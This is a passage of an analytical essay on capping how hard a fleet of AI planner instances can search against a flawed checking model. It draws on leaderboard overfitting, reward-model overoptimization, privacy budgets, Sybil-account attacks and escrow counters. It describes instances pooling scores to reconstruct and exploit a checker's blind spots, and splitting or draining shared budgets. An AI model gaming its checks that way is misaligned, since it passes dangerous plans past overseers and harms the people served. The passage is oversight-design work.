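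Blum and Hardt also offer a version of the Ladder that calculates its margin from how much a new submission differs from the previous best. Zheng found that a single account can defeat it by changing two labels at a time. If both changes are right, the error rate falls by 2/n, which exceeds the margin of about 1.4/n for such a small change. The Ladder then reports the improvement, and the participant can move on to another pair.

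Blum and Hardt note that keeping a separate Ladder for each team assumes that nobody uses several accounts. Their alternative keeps one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard. A submission then earns a new score only if it clearly beats the record for one of those places, no matter who set it. If there are ten places, opening more accounts does not increase the number of improvements the leaderboard can report. The drawback of this shared limit on answers is that honest newcomers learn nothing from a submission that falls short of every place.

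### Would a fleet of AI instances behave like the competitors?

A thousand water planners that share their scores are in the same position as one participant with a thousand accounts. An operator could still give each town its own Ladder, telling its planner about a new schedule only when it clearly beats the one in use. This would slow planners trying to infer small errors from many scores, but it wouldn't address the valve flaw, because a faulty schedule with a top score would beat the current one by more than any reasonable margin the first time an instance produced it.

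The reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle don't cover this kind of flaw either. They concern average accuracy over thousands of items, and an error in one plan out of 100,000 would be far too rare to show up in that average.

The water fleet also uses its test more heavily. Feldman and colleagues estimate that ImageNet's test images have been used for hundreds of published results and probably thousands of further queries, while the fleet checks 16,000 candidates in one round. In 17 rounds, it would pass the 257,000 models that the standard calculation allows for a test of 50,000 images. Accounting for similarity among candidates would extend that to about 65 rounds, but similarity is less reassuring for plans than for image classifiers because similar schedules may all contain the same dangerous defect.

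The competitors' behavior is the hardest part of this evidence to apply to AI instances. ImageNet researchers published their methods and built on one another's work for years. This did no visible damage to the test, which suggests that sharing ways of doing the task is fairly safe. As far as these studies show, the researchers did not pool their scores to reconstruct the hidden labels, and Feldman and colleagues doubt that a well-intentioned researcher would mount an effective attack by accident. Instances of one system could pool every score automatically, and if their training rewards them for passing the check, they may use whatever raises the score.

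Kaggle's competitors also had a practical reason to be honest, because fitting the public part of the test could not win them the final ranking. An operator could give AI instances a similar reason by using a second checking model, which they cannot query while planning, to decide which schedules the towns carry out. This would help only with errors that the two models do not share, and the instances would start to learn the second model's errors too if they could see which schedules it rejected.

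## Who could hold a global budget, and what would it count?

Whoever holds the budget for the thousand water planners can count only what it can see, so the choice of unit limits who can hold the budget. A cloud provider can measure the computing time a planner uses but can't tell how many schedules the planner rejected. The company that runs the checking model can count schedules but may not know who sent them.

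### Nats, candidates and computing time

Limits on single instances are already expressed in nats, so a global budget in nats would be a simple extension. Measuring the nats used requires an agreed base distribution and access to the whole selection process, and usually only the planner's developer has both. Anyone else could estimate the nats used by applying the best-of-n formula to the number of candidates an instance reports, but would have to trust that number.

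Nats are also hard to compare between planners that select in different ways. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compares best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error to produce higher-scoring outputs. Both methods optimized against flawed scoring models, while a separate "gold" model stood in for the truth. Reinforcement learning used far more nats to produce the same improvement or the same damage. Its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, much faster than that of best-of-n. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the same difference. A cap of 1,835 nats would therefore limit a fleet that used best-of-16 differently from one that had trained its planners against the checking model.

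The two methods looked more alike when the researchers measured optimization by the rise in the flawed model's score. The checking model's operator could measure that rise, and a budget holder could count it against the budget. But a schedule that was really better would then use as much of the budget as an overrated one with the same score.

Candidates are easier to count because the checking model's operator can count them as they are checked, without the planner's cooperation. The count also has a simple link to harm, because each extra candidate drawn from the base distribution adds at most the same small chance that a faulty candidate passes.

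This link breaks if an instance selects among candidates before it submits one. Suppose a planner uses its own rough simulator, which also leaves out the pressure surge, to sort through 10,000 schedules and submits the best one. The operator records one candidate, but the chance that it is a faulty pass is about 10 percent rather than 1 in 100,000. A planner could also combine schedules for fifty towns into one plan that counts as a single candidate, unless the operator counted each town separately.

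A count of candidates also gives equal weight to queries that reveal little about the checking model and queries that reveal a lot. An instance that resubmits yesterday's schedule uses as much of the budget as one that changes a single valve speed to test whether the checking model detects the change.

Cloud providers can easily meter computing time, but it has the loosest connection to harm. Most of it may go into simulating sound schedules, and a better search algorithm gets more selection out of the same chips. A cap on computing would also do very little about copying, which takes almost no computing.

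### Charging for what the answers reveal

The operator decides what each answer contains, so it can also count the bits it gives out. In the earlier example with 4,000 minor settings, the bit count tracked the danger from pooled inference quite well. Telling the instances whether each of 16,000 schedules scored above average takes 16,000 bits, and a pooled vote using those answers reached 94 points. Naming the best of each instance's 16 candidates takes 4,000 bits and led to 81 points. Pass-or-fail answers, with one schedule in a hundred passing, carry about 1,300 bits and led to 70 points.

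*The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a hidden test set that gives only yes-or-no answers, so each query leaks at most one bit. Thresholdout, from Dwork and colleagues, counts only informative answers. Its budget falls by one each time the training and test results differ too much, and it stops answering when the budget runs out.

A water company could try something similar by counting a planner's check against the budget only when the checking model disagreed with the planner's own simulator. Most ordinary schedules would then use none of the budget, but the worst schedules wouldn't either. If both models leave out the surge, their results for the fast-closing valve will match, and the faulty schedule will pass without using any of the budget. Thresholdout avoids this because its two data sets are separate samples with different chance errors.

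Bits are also a poor measure of the effects of copying. When one schedule in a hundred passes, learning that a particular schedule has passed gives only 6.6 bits of information. But if that schedule has the valve flaw and is copied to a thousand towns, it can burst mains in all of them.

### Putting a price on risk

The unit closest to harm is the accepted probability of a faulty pass. At the error rate assumed so far, a limit of 1 percent per round allows about 1,005 candidates. But nobody can measure the error rate directly. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the same candidates would carry a risk of nearly 10 percent, while the recorded risk would still be 1 percent.

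To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, engineers would need to test about 300,000 ordinary schedules that passed the check and find none faulty. They would have to find out what each schedule does in real pipes, because the checking model is what they are testing. The result would apply only to schedules from the base distribution.

Failures that happen together make pricing harder still. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends that firms keep a register of which agents share a model, prompts, tools or credentials. It treats two otherwise identical agents as materially safer if they run on different base models, and warns against setting a total risk limit as if agents were independent. Firms should revalidate the whole fleet when a shared model's version changes. The same register could list which version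 of the checking model each town uses.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) comes closest to a complete design for a shared risk budget. A trusted program outside the agents' control estimates how much loss could remain from each action after refunds and recovery. It adds that amount to a running total and refuses any action that would take the total over the limit. The agents can't set these estimates themselves, and an action of unknown type gets the highest estimate that might apply.

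Mohammadi simulated fifty purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, for an owner willing to risk $250,000 in total. A price alert made them all try to buy at once. With only a limit on each agent, losses exceeded the owner's tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that amount. With a thousand agents and the same tolerance, losses averaged 48 times the tolerance. The shared budget kept losses near half the tolerance at every fleet size, because each order used up 52 percent of its value in budget, while the average loss was 25 percent. It also blocked most of the orders prompted by the alert.

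These results depend on correct prices. When the program charged half the proper amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32 percent of runs. When it charged four times the proper amount, only 5 percent of the proposed business went through. Mohammadi prefers errors of overcharging because people notice them. In another test, the alert also cut the owner's recoverable share of each order from 75 to 25 percent. Losses then exceeded the limit in 59 percent of runs, while the accounts showed nothing wrong. Raising prices during the rush helped only if the program reacted almost at once.

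For the water fleet, the checking model would be the obvious way to set how much of the budget each schedule uses, but it would assign the smallest amounts to the schedules it wrongly considers excellent. Mohammadi's program also counts only actions against the budget, so instances could keep learning about the checking model without using any of it, as long as they didn't act. A sensible compromise is to set the limit as a level of risk and enforce it by counting candidates and bits, with a wide margin because the conversion from risk to counts is uncertain.

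### A budget manager already in use

LinkedIn built a system that works this way to protect privacy. It lets marketers ask which articles a given audience reads, and adds random noise so that they can't identify individual members. Enough queries would still weaken this protection. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) describes a budget manager that prevents this by counting each analyst's use and refusing further queries when the budget runs out.

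The manager tracks two budgets. An information budget of about 3,000 a month covers the results an analyst receives, and a list of ten articles with their readership uses about 20 of it. A call budget of 30 limits the number of queries of the riskiest type. Before each query, the manager checks that the remaining budget covers the amount the query is expected to use, and afterwards it deducts the amount actually used. All of LinkedIn's data centers deduct from the same record, so an analyst can't get a new budget by switching to another one. The copies of the record take a moment to synchronize, so someone who queried two centers at once might exceed the budget slightly.

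LinkedIn first tracked analysts' budget use without enforcing a limit. The information budget it then proposed would have left more than 93 percent of analysts unaffected, and the call budget more than 95 percent. The company chose these limits to stop particular attacks because the general privacy guarantee was weak. Differential privacy expresses the leak as a number, ε. Rogers and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee stops meaning much when ε is above about 1, and their monthly ε is 34.9.

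LinkedIn gives each analyst a separate budget, on the assumption that analysts do not collude. Rogers and colleagues acknowledge that analysts who shared their results would in effect multiply the budgets. By their formula, ten analysts who pooled all their results would raise ε to about 168. LinkedIn gives everyone the same noisy answer to the same question on the same day, so a group can't average the noise away, but it can still split different questions among its members.

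Rogers and colleagues mention that all analysts at one company could share a budget instead. That rule would have covered Baidu's thirty ImageNet accounts if the organizers had known who owned them.

LinkedIn can justify refreshing the budgets every month because it keeps the data for only 30 days. But a flaw in a checking model lasts until somebody fixes it, so what the instances have learned about it remains useful after a refresh. When Rogers and colleagues described LinkedIn's system, only trusted partners could use it. The system therefore shows that a company can run such a budget across data centers, but not that the budget withstands determined collusion.

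### What each possible holder can see and refuse

| Possible holder | Instances it sees | Power to refuse | Interest in refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of the checking model | All that submit plans to it | Can withhold the check | Avoids blame for faulty passes but may lose fees |
| Developer of the agents | Those on its own servers | Can slow or suspend them | Protects its reputation but loses sales |
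| Cloud provider | Its customers and the capacity they rent | Can cut off capacity | Weak, unless the law makes it responsible |
| Regulator | Those that others report | Can order the others to refuse | Answers to the public |
| Industry body | Those that members report | Only what members have agreed to | Depends on its members' support |

A developer could count nats for its own agents. But if three developers' planners use the same checking model, no developer sees the total, and none sees the instances that people run from downloaded models. Even tracing an agent to the person running it is difficult. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) says the ability to do this is missing and proposes planting a marker for the agent to read, so that the company hosting its language model can find the session and account. The method covers only agents that run on hosted models.

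Identifiers for agents would help a budget holder group instances by owner. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes attaching them to agents' outputs and to the requests agents send to other services. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds that an identifier could link an agent to a legally responsible person, and link the helper agents it creates back to it. This would make Sybil identities harder to use, because thirty agents with one owner would no longer look like thirty customers. The link need not be public. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes national infrastructure in China that hides the owner from businesses and reserves disclosure for a lawful authority. An operator under such a scheme would still need a way to tell that two accounts had the same owner.

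These identifiers record who an agent belongs to and, in some proposals, what it can do. Chan and colleagues suggest certificates that list an agent's tools, capabilities, degree of freedom to act and handling of sensitive data. None of this information shows how many plans the agent has tested against a model or how hard it selected among them.

Proposals for cloud providers have a similar gap. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that providers should keep records, verify what customers do and act against those who break rules. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests extending customer checks to large companies that use their own computers, which no outside provider would otherwise see. The records would cover identity and computing, so a provider that sees a water company's planner running all night can't tell whether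 it is simulating pipes carefully or searching for a high score.

US export law now counts total computing capacity in a way that resembles a global budget. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) summarizes a Commerce Department rule from November 2026. Suppliers need a license to send certain chips to a data center that gives a restricted company access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau, China or certain other countries. The limit is about the maximum computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The count includes linked data centers that share resources or workloads, so a customer can't stay under the limit by spreading work across them. The rule counts chip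 capacity rather than the computing that related AI models have used, and it doesn't track selection.

The rule also shows how little providers may currently know about who uses their capacity. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and data centers may have to find out who their customers' customers are and how they use the capacity, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to ask. The department's authority is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules.

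*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers log usage by customer and refuse unverified customers above a threshold, while regulators inspect the logs. The same division of work would suit a budget for selection, with the checking model's operator in the provider's place. The regulator would not have to approve each of 16,000 schedules a round, which it would be too slow to do.

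### Should the checking model's operator hold the budget?

The strongest reason to choose the operator is that every plan has to pass its check, whichever company built the planner and wherever it runs. The operator can count candidates and bits exactly, and it can keep a single total without knowing who is asking. The same queries use up the same amount of that total whether they come from one account or thirty, so false identities don't enlarge it. LinkedIn has to assume that analysts don't collude because it gives each one a separate budget.

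The operator can also refuse before any harm occurs. Mohammadi tested a circuit breaker that stopped the fleet once observed losses reached the limit. When the delay in observing losses was as long as the buying rush, they reached 2.2 times the tolerance. Tracing a burst main to a schedule might take days, and by then a fleet whose instances copy one another could have used the same schedule in every town. Keeping the accounts shouldn't slow the checks much. In Mohammadi's test, reserving and confirming a charge took about 2.6 millionths of a second, although this was on one machine with no backup copies.

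The main weakness is that the operator can't see what happens before a plan arrives, including messages between instances and any use of a planner's own simulator or a private copy of the checking model. The operator would need the developers to report how their planners choose plans, and would have to compare submitted schedules with a record of ordinary ones.

The operator's interests are also mixed. An operator that charges for each check loses money whenever it refuses one, and setting a low budget amounts to admitting that its model has errors. Chan and colleagues give the cautionary example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checking. One study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than others. Refusing a check is also hard if it leaves a town with no schedule for tomorrow. The operator would need a fallback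 that the town could use without a new check, such as a trusted backup controller.

These problems are reasons to limit the operator's role, but not to give the budget to someone who can't see the plans. The operator could track use of the budget and refuse plans that would exceed it, while a regulator set the limit and had outsiders audit the records. Water companies would report burst mains directly to the regulator, so that the operator isn't the main judge of its own model's error rate.

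The arrangement would still miss errors that several checking models share. If two suppliers built their models from the same pipe simulator, a planner could learn from one model that the surge is missing and exploit the same gap in the other, while each supplier recorded only part of the search. A regulator or industry body would have to find out which models share an origin and combine their budgets.

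## How can one budget be divided without being drained?

If the checking model's operator counts the budget as a single total, false accounts can't enlarge it, but they can use it up. If the operator checks 16,000 schedules a round for whoever asks first, one company could submit all 16,000 before most towns had sent any. Giving each account its own share would prevent that only until the company opened more accounts. Web browser designers face a similar problem with personal data, and their solution is the closest worked-out example.

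### Privacy budgets in web browsers

Advertisers want to know which ads lead to purchases, and they often find out by tracking people from site to site. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, is drafting an alternative called Attribution. The browser keeps a private list of the ads a person has seen. When the person buys something, the shop's site can request an encrypted report from the browser on which of those ads were relevant. An outside service sums many reports, adds random noise and gives the shop only the total.

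Even a noisy total reveals a little about each person. Differential privacy measures how much with ε: one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.11. Ten such results can together reach a factor of about 2.7, which is ε = 1. The values of ε therefore add up, and a privacy budget caps their sum. The factor e^ε is a limit much like the quantilizer's 1/q.

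In Attribution's original design, each browser keeps a separate weekly budget for every site that requests reports. The browser deducts from a site's budget only for weeks when the person saw a relevant ad. If a shop requests a report at ε = 0.2 for a purchase worth half the maximum value, the browser deducts 0.1 for each of those weeks.

### How separate budgets fail without collusion

Researchers already knew that sites could combine their budgets by colluding. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that separate budgets can fail even when no sites collude.

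This can happen when one party's results shape the data another party sees. Suppose ten shops each ask a question whose answer depends on whether one person's record is in the data. Noise makes each answer correct only three times in four, so a "yes" is three times as likely if the record is there. Each shop then changes its advertising based on its answer, which changes the ads thousands of people see. An eleventh shop measures the effect of those ads. Its own budget is meant to limit any increase in the odds that the record is there to a factor of 3. But if all ten answers were "yes" and the eleventh shop can work them out from the ads, those odds rise by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000.

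Separate budgets can also fail when designers put a shared cap on top of them, because the cap's refusals leak information. Suppose twenty shops each ask one such question, and ask a second only if the first answer is "yes". Each shop's budget covers two questions, and a shared cap allows 30 in total. About 15 shops will try to ask again if the record is there, and about five if it isn't. The cap therefore has a 99.6 percent chance of running out if the record is there, and a 1.4 percent chance if it isn't. A newcomer whose question is refused can raise its estimate of the odds that the record is there by a factor of about 72 without receiving an answer, although its own budget was meant to limit that factor to 9.

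In both cases, Tholoniat and colleagues prove that the leak to one party can reach ε + nε′, where ε is the party's own budget, n is the number of other parties, and ε′ is some fixed positive amount. The excess can therefore grow in proportion to the number of other parties. For the shared cap, the theorem applies at ε = 1 once there are at least 18 other parties. Both theorems show only that such cases exist, so they don't measure how much ordinary advertising leaks.

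Attribution hides refusals by sending a blank report, but according to W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a site that knows it has relevant ads can still learn something about whether others have used up the shared limit. Tholoniat and colleagues show that separate budgets would be sound if every party used a completely separate stream of data and no shared limit ever blocked a query, but they consider those conditions almost certainly unattainable.

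These theorems concern what someone can learn about a record, so they don't change the expected number of burst mains. But they show that counting only an instance's own queries can understate what it has learned about the checking model. If every water planner reads regional demand data, and other towns' schedules affect those data, a planner can learn from checks that other instances made. Refusals could also be informative, because if instances search harder after a promising result, an early refusal suggests that others have found something.

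### Why a shared budget is easy to drain

A global budget avoids both failures because it counts everything the parties receive. The eleventh shop can learn no more from the ads than the first ten answers revealed, and the budget has already counted those answers. The newcomer's refusal also depends only on answers it has counted. Information can still pass between parties, but the total can't exceed the cap.

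A shared total lets one party use up what the others need. Any website can call Attribution, and new domain names are cheap. Tholoniat and colleagues describe a malicious site that registers ads for many Sybil domains (sites that look separate but have one owner) and automatically sends the visitor through them. Each domain requests a report and uses up its own allowance. If the global budget is 8 and each site may use 1, eight domains can exhaust it in a single visit. Honest shops then receive blank reports, which make their totals wrong as well as incomplete.

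Simple limits don't stop the budget from being drained. A cap on the number of requests would mostly restrict harmless ones, because many requests use none of the budget. An hourly cap on budget use would stop a sudden attack but not a slow one. A cap on budget use per click would help more, but a popular site could still drain the budget over many clicks by the same person.

### Tying the budget to genuine user actions

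Tholoniat and colleagues' remedy, called Big Bird, uses the normal pattern of advertising, in which a person sees an ad on one site and then buys something on another. The browser should use up budget only when both have happened. Big Bird therefore sets one quota for each site that shows ads and another for each site that measures purchases. It also lets only two or three sites open new quotas after a single user action, such as a click, which leaves room for an ordinary redirect.

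Before sending a report, the browser checks the requesting site's budget, the global budget and all the relevant quotas. If any of them is too low, the browser leaves that week's data out of the report and deducts nothing. With a global budget of 8, a quota of 1 for each purchase site and a limit of two sites per action, an attacker needs at least eight purchase sites and four genuine actions to drain one browser's global budget. The attacker must repeat this on every other browser.

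The researchers tested Big Bird on data from the advertising company Criteo, adjusted to represent 1.4 million devices. They simulated an attacker with 25 false domains and the traffic of the ten busiest sites. Without an attack, the median error in honest advertisers' measurements was 5.2 percent. The attack raised it to 48.5 percent with an unprotected global budget, but only to 5.5 percent with Big Bird. An attacker who knew every device's remaining quotas could raise the error to 28.6 percent even with Big Bird. The researchers treat this as a worst case that real attackers probably couldn't reach.

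Adding more false domains made little difference. Increasing the number from 5 to 100 raised the ordinary attacker's effect from 5.2 to 6.4 percent, and the fully informed attacker gained nothing beyond 10 domains. Attracting real visitors mattered more. The error fell from 29.0 to 10.9 percent when the fully informed attacker controlled the sites ranked 41 to 50 by traffic instead of the top ten.

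The size of the quotas mattered too. When the quota for sites that show ads was 0.5, it blocked so many honest reports that the error reached 14.0 percent even with no attack. With a quota of 5, the attacker could use enough of the global budget to raise the error to about 20 percent. Values between 1 and 2 gave the best results, but those figures apply to one company's data. Big Bird also doesn't stop bots from faking ad views and purchases, or protect honest sites that work with malicious partners.

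Tholoniat and colleagues, two of whom edit the draft standard, report that it now includes Big Bird's algorithm and a section on the limitations of separate budgets. But W3C gives the global budget a smaller role than they do. To serve many sites, the global budget must be several times larger than each site's own, and W3C concludes that such a loose limit can't meaningfully protect privacy by itself. At ε = 8, for example, one person's data could change the probability of a result by a factor of about 3,000. W3C therefore treats the separate budgets as the main protection, despite their flawed guarantee, and the global budget as a fallback against coordinated attacks.

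The standard is still a working draft. *WG New Spec*, a review record from the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, lists no trackers for browser implementations yet, but it reports that the Chromium, Mozilla and WebKit projects have all worked on early versions of similar code.

### What could count as a genuine action for an AI instance?

A click would be weak evidence of a real need, because an AI agent can operate a browser. The operator needs evidence that is hard to fake and that no one can multiply by starting more instances.

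Dividing the budget by physical pipe network would work for the water fleet. The operator could give each registered network 16 candidates a day, however many instances or accounts its water company uses. A company with no pipes would get nothing, even if it had a thousand false accounts. Before renewing a network's allowance, the operator could require pump readings showing that the town had used the previous day's schedule.

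Many tasks have no physical object to register. An instance that writes software or searches for new drugs might need a named person to approve each project, so that people's time limits the number of projects. That would be less secure than registering pipes, because one person can approve hundreds of projects without reading them.

In Attribution, each browser has its own budget, so an attacker has to drain them one at a time. Here, all the towns share the checking model's single budget, and draining it once would leave the whole fleet without checks. The operator would therefore need to reserve each town's allowance in advance.

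### Equal shares, shares by need and prices

The simplest method is to divide the budget equally. This relies on the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the failures are connected. If 1,000 towns equally divide a 1 percent risk of a burst main per round, each town gets 0.001 percent, or one candidate.

The union bound can be very cautious when failures happen together. If all thousand mains always burst on the same days, each town could have a 1 percent risk and the chance of a day with any burst would still be 1 percent. But every main would burst on that day, so an operator should allow each town this higher risk only if the number of failures doesn't matter.

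Equal shares also don't account for need. Suppose three towns share 48 candidates. An ordinary candidate is sound half the time in town A, a quarter of the time in town B, and one time in 20 in town C. Dividing the candidates by need would give each one to the town where it most increases the chance of finding a sound schedule.

| Town | Equal share | Chance of a sound schedule | Share by need | Chance of a sound schedule |
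|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | over 99.9% | 6 | 98.4% |
| B | 16 | 99.0% | 11 | 95.8% |
| C | 16 | 56.0% | 31 | 79.6% |

Dividing by need cuts the expected number of towns without a sound schedule from 0.45 to 0.26. The combined risk of a faulty pass stays at about 0.048 percent, because the towns still check 48 candidates in total. But town C's own risk nearly doubles, from 0.016 to 0.031 percent. Its residents might accept the higher risk for a better chance of a sound schedule, but someone should ask them.

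*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) automates the unequal division of a risk budget among agents that work in sequence, such as one that flies a drone into a room and another that flies it to the next. The method divides the total permitted risk into small equal parts, then builds the sequence one stage at a time. At each stage, it tries giving the new agent different numbers of parts and keeps the best partial sequence for each amount of risk used so far. This avoids testing every possible sequence, of which there can be exponentially many.

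Each sequence has a loss level that it will exceed only with the permitted probability, and the method looks for the sequence where that level is lowest. For the drone, the loss measures how close it comes to an obstacle. Shabadi and Alur prove that the result is close to the best possible when the agents' losses are independent, given enough samples and a fine enough division of the risk. They also report that the method tolerated some correlation in experiments. The water operator couldn't use the method directly, because it requires measuring each agent's losses, and the checking model hides the losses that matter.

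The operator may not know the towns' needs either, and a town that wants a larger share can exaggerate. Charging for candidates would discourage this. Suppose each candidate costs 1.07 percent of what a sound schedule is worth to a town, and each town buys candidates as long as the next one is worth its price. Town A then buys 6, town B buys 11 and town C buys 31, the same division as before. The operator can find this price by trial. At 2 percent the towns ask for only 32 candidates in total, and at 0.5 percent they ask for 66.

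Pricing favors buyers with more money. If town C had half as much to spend on a sound schedule, it would buy 17 candidates instead of 31, even though its need would be the same. A buyer gains no advantage from false accounts, because they don't lower the price. But a rich buyer could drain the budget on purpose, and money alone would not replace what it had used.

### Paying with new data

Statisticians have designed databases whose users replenish what their queries use up. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (Aharoni and Rosset, 2013) describes a Quality Preserving Database that many research groups can test hypotheses on. Each test carries some risk of a false discovery, and the database's manager caps the total risk. Without new data, later researchers would have to accept less and less risk per test and would miss more real effects. Every researcher therefore adds enough data to make up for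 the risk their test uses.

In one example, a database has 857 samples, exactly enough for researcher A to run a planned test at a 5 percent risk of a false discovery. Before A runs it, researcher B runs another test that uses 0.1 percentage points of that risk, leaving A 4.9 percent. A now needs 863 samples to have the same chance of detecting a real effect of the size A is looking for, so B has to add six samples or pay for them.

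The full scheme can continue indefinitely. A test that adds c samples may use a fraction 1 − q^c of the remaining risk, where q is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If q is 0.99, a test that adds ten samples may use about 9.6 percent of what remains. The remaining risk shrinks but never reaches zero, and later tests need less of it because the database has grown. Harder tests must add more samples, but for many common kinds of test the number required has a fixed upper limit, however many tests came before.

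A variation restores some of the budget after each discovery. It roughly limits the share of discoveries that are false, whereas the basic budget limits the chance of making even one false discovery. In one of Aharoni and Rosset's simulations, the basic budget allowed 10 tests, which produced an average of 0.28 true discoveries and 0.04 false ones. The best version of the variation allowed about 18 tests, with an average of 0.50 true discoveries and 0.07 false ones.

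Woodworth and colleagues point out that this scheme does not allow for adaptive queries. Their database charges for every query, and the price falls as more queries arrive. If answers must be accurate to within 10 percentage points, the first query costs 9,600 samples and the thousandth costs 9.6. Someone who fixes the queries in advance will almost certainly pay no more than about 76,000 samples for a thousand queries, or about 142,000 for a million.

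The database also checks each query on two separate sets of data. If the results differ too much, it stops using both sets, and whoever sent the query pays whatever is still needed to buy sets three times as large. Queries fixed in advance are very unlikely to trigger this, so almost everyone who pays the high price has adapted their queries enough to fit the data's peculiarities. This works without identifying users, and an attacker who uses up the data has to pay to replace it.

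In return for using a checking model, instances would have to contribute evidence from the real world, not more simulations. The thousand towns could do this by reporting what happened after each schedule. If the faulty schedules always get the top score and the towns report every burst main, a day without a burst shows that none of that day's 16,000 candidates had the flaw. After 19 such days, the operator could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below one in 100,000. This takes much less work than testing 300,000 ordinary schedules on real pipes, but it would miss harm that nobody notices and errors that selection hasn't yet favored.

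### Restoring the budget by repairing the model

Engineers can also use reports to repair the checking model, which restores the budget. Suppose the model's error rate of one in 100,000 comes from ten separate flaws, each affecting one candidate in a million. Fixing one flaw would raise the limit for a 1 percent risk per round from about 1,005 candidates to about 1,117, and fixing five would raise it to about 2,010.

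Repair restores a budget quickly when a few common flaws cause most of the harm, but very slowly when the harm comes from many rare ones. At 16,000 candidates a round and one round a day, the fleet would probably find all ten flaws within a year. If the same error rate came from a thousand flaws, each affecting one candidate in 100 million, the fleet would find only about 57 in that time, and fixing those would lower the error rate by less than 6 percent.

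Water companies also need a reason to report flaws, since a report may bring blame or mean giving up a schedule that looks cheap to run. The operator could reward the finder with some of the restored budget, up to 112 candidates for the first of the ten flaws. But this would also encourage instances to search for flaws, so the operator would have to make sure they reported what they found without acting on it or passing it to other instances.

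A repair can be too narrow. If engineers make the model reject valves that close in under five seconds, the planners may settle on valves that close in just over five. The operator could test each repaired model against past schedules whose real outcomes are secret. *The Generic Holdout* proposes that scientific journals similarly keep some data in a vault for a final check on papers that have passed review. Those data could confirm a vast number of true hypotheses and would be used up only after catching several false ones. The operator's secret outcomes could likewise be reused for many good repairs, but each failed repair would reveal something about them.

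Engineers can't fix a flaw fast enough if instances copy it in the meantime. The operator would have to block similar schedules as soon as it received the first report, even if that meant rejecting some sound ones until the flaw was fixed.

Even without copying, the fleet may find flaws faster than engineers can fix them. Suppose the errors come from many rare flaws and each repair takes ten days. At 16 candidates per town, or 16,000 a day, the fleet finds a new flaw about every six days, so more than 20 would be waiting for repair after a year. At 8 per town, it would find one about every twelve and a half days, which gives the engineers enough time to fix each one. In this example, the engineers can keep up with at most 10,000 candidates a day, so an operator that relies on repair should also base its budget on how fast its engineers can work.

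## Can a global budget be kept when no single party runs the instances?

So far, one operator has run the checking model and kept the count. Suppose instead that sixteen organizations each run the model at their own site, for planners belonging to hundreds of water companies. Nobody can see all the checks, but keeping a global budget may still be possible.

Keeping a global budget without a single operator involves several different problems. Database designers worked out long ago how honest sites can stay within a shared total without a central counter, and cryptography can handle a limited number of dishonest sites. False identities are harder to deal with because every remedy has a drawback. Private search remains unsolved, because a company with its own copy of the checking model can look for errors in it without anyone else knowing.

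### Honest sites can share a total without a central counter

Suppose the sixteen sites may run 1,600 checks between them in a round, enough for 100 towns at 16 candidates each. Each site could look up the latest total before it runs a check, but updates to the total take time to reach the other sites. If the sites have used 1,500 checks and each sees that 100 are left, each could run 100 more before the others' checks show up in its total, bringing the round to 3,100.

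The alternative is to set part of the total aside in advance. O'Neil proposed this in *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986) for databases where many users draw on the same quantity, such as a product's stock. When a customer starts an order, the system puts the necessary amount in escrow, which guarantees that it will still be there when the order goes through. Everyone else can use the rest. If the customer cancels, the amount returns to stock. A planner could likewise reserve 16 checks, use nine and return the other seven.

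O'Neil compares this to a company making a deal on several continents. An escrow officer withdraws only the money that the deal requires. If a hurricane or a revolution then cuts off one of the places, the company can keep doing business with its other funds.

Sites also need a safe way to change their shares. In *The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994), two air bases have 80 aircraft each and must keep at least 100 between them. Each base sets itself a minimum of 50, so it can send out 30 aircraft without consulting the other. A base can lower its minimum only after the other reports that it has raised its own. If that report is lost, some aircraft stay on the ground unnecessarily, but the total can't fall below 100.

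*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) turned the idea into a data structure called a bounded counter. It records what each site has received, passed on to other sites and used. Only the site itself can add to the figures for what it has passed on or used, so its own copy of those figures is always complete. Its copy may not yet include units that another site has sent it, so its estimate of what it has left may be too low, but never too high.

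A site running low requests half the difference between its share and that of a better-supplied site. If it has 10 checks left and the other site has 90, it receives 40. Each request includes the amount the better-supplied site has already transferred, so a repeated message doesn't trigger a second transfer.

Balegas and colleagues tested bounded counters across three data centers in the United States and Europe, with 6,000 units to spend. Ordinary replicated counters allowed overspending that grew with the number of users, while bounded counters never allowed any. Most requests were fast, with occasional delays when a site had to get units from another, mainly as the total ran out.

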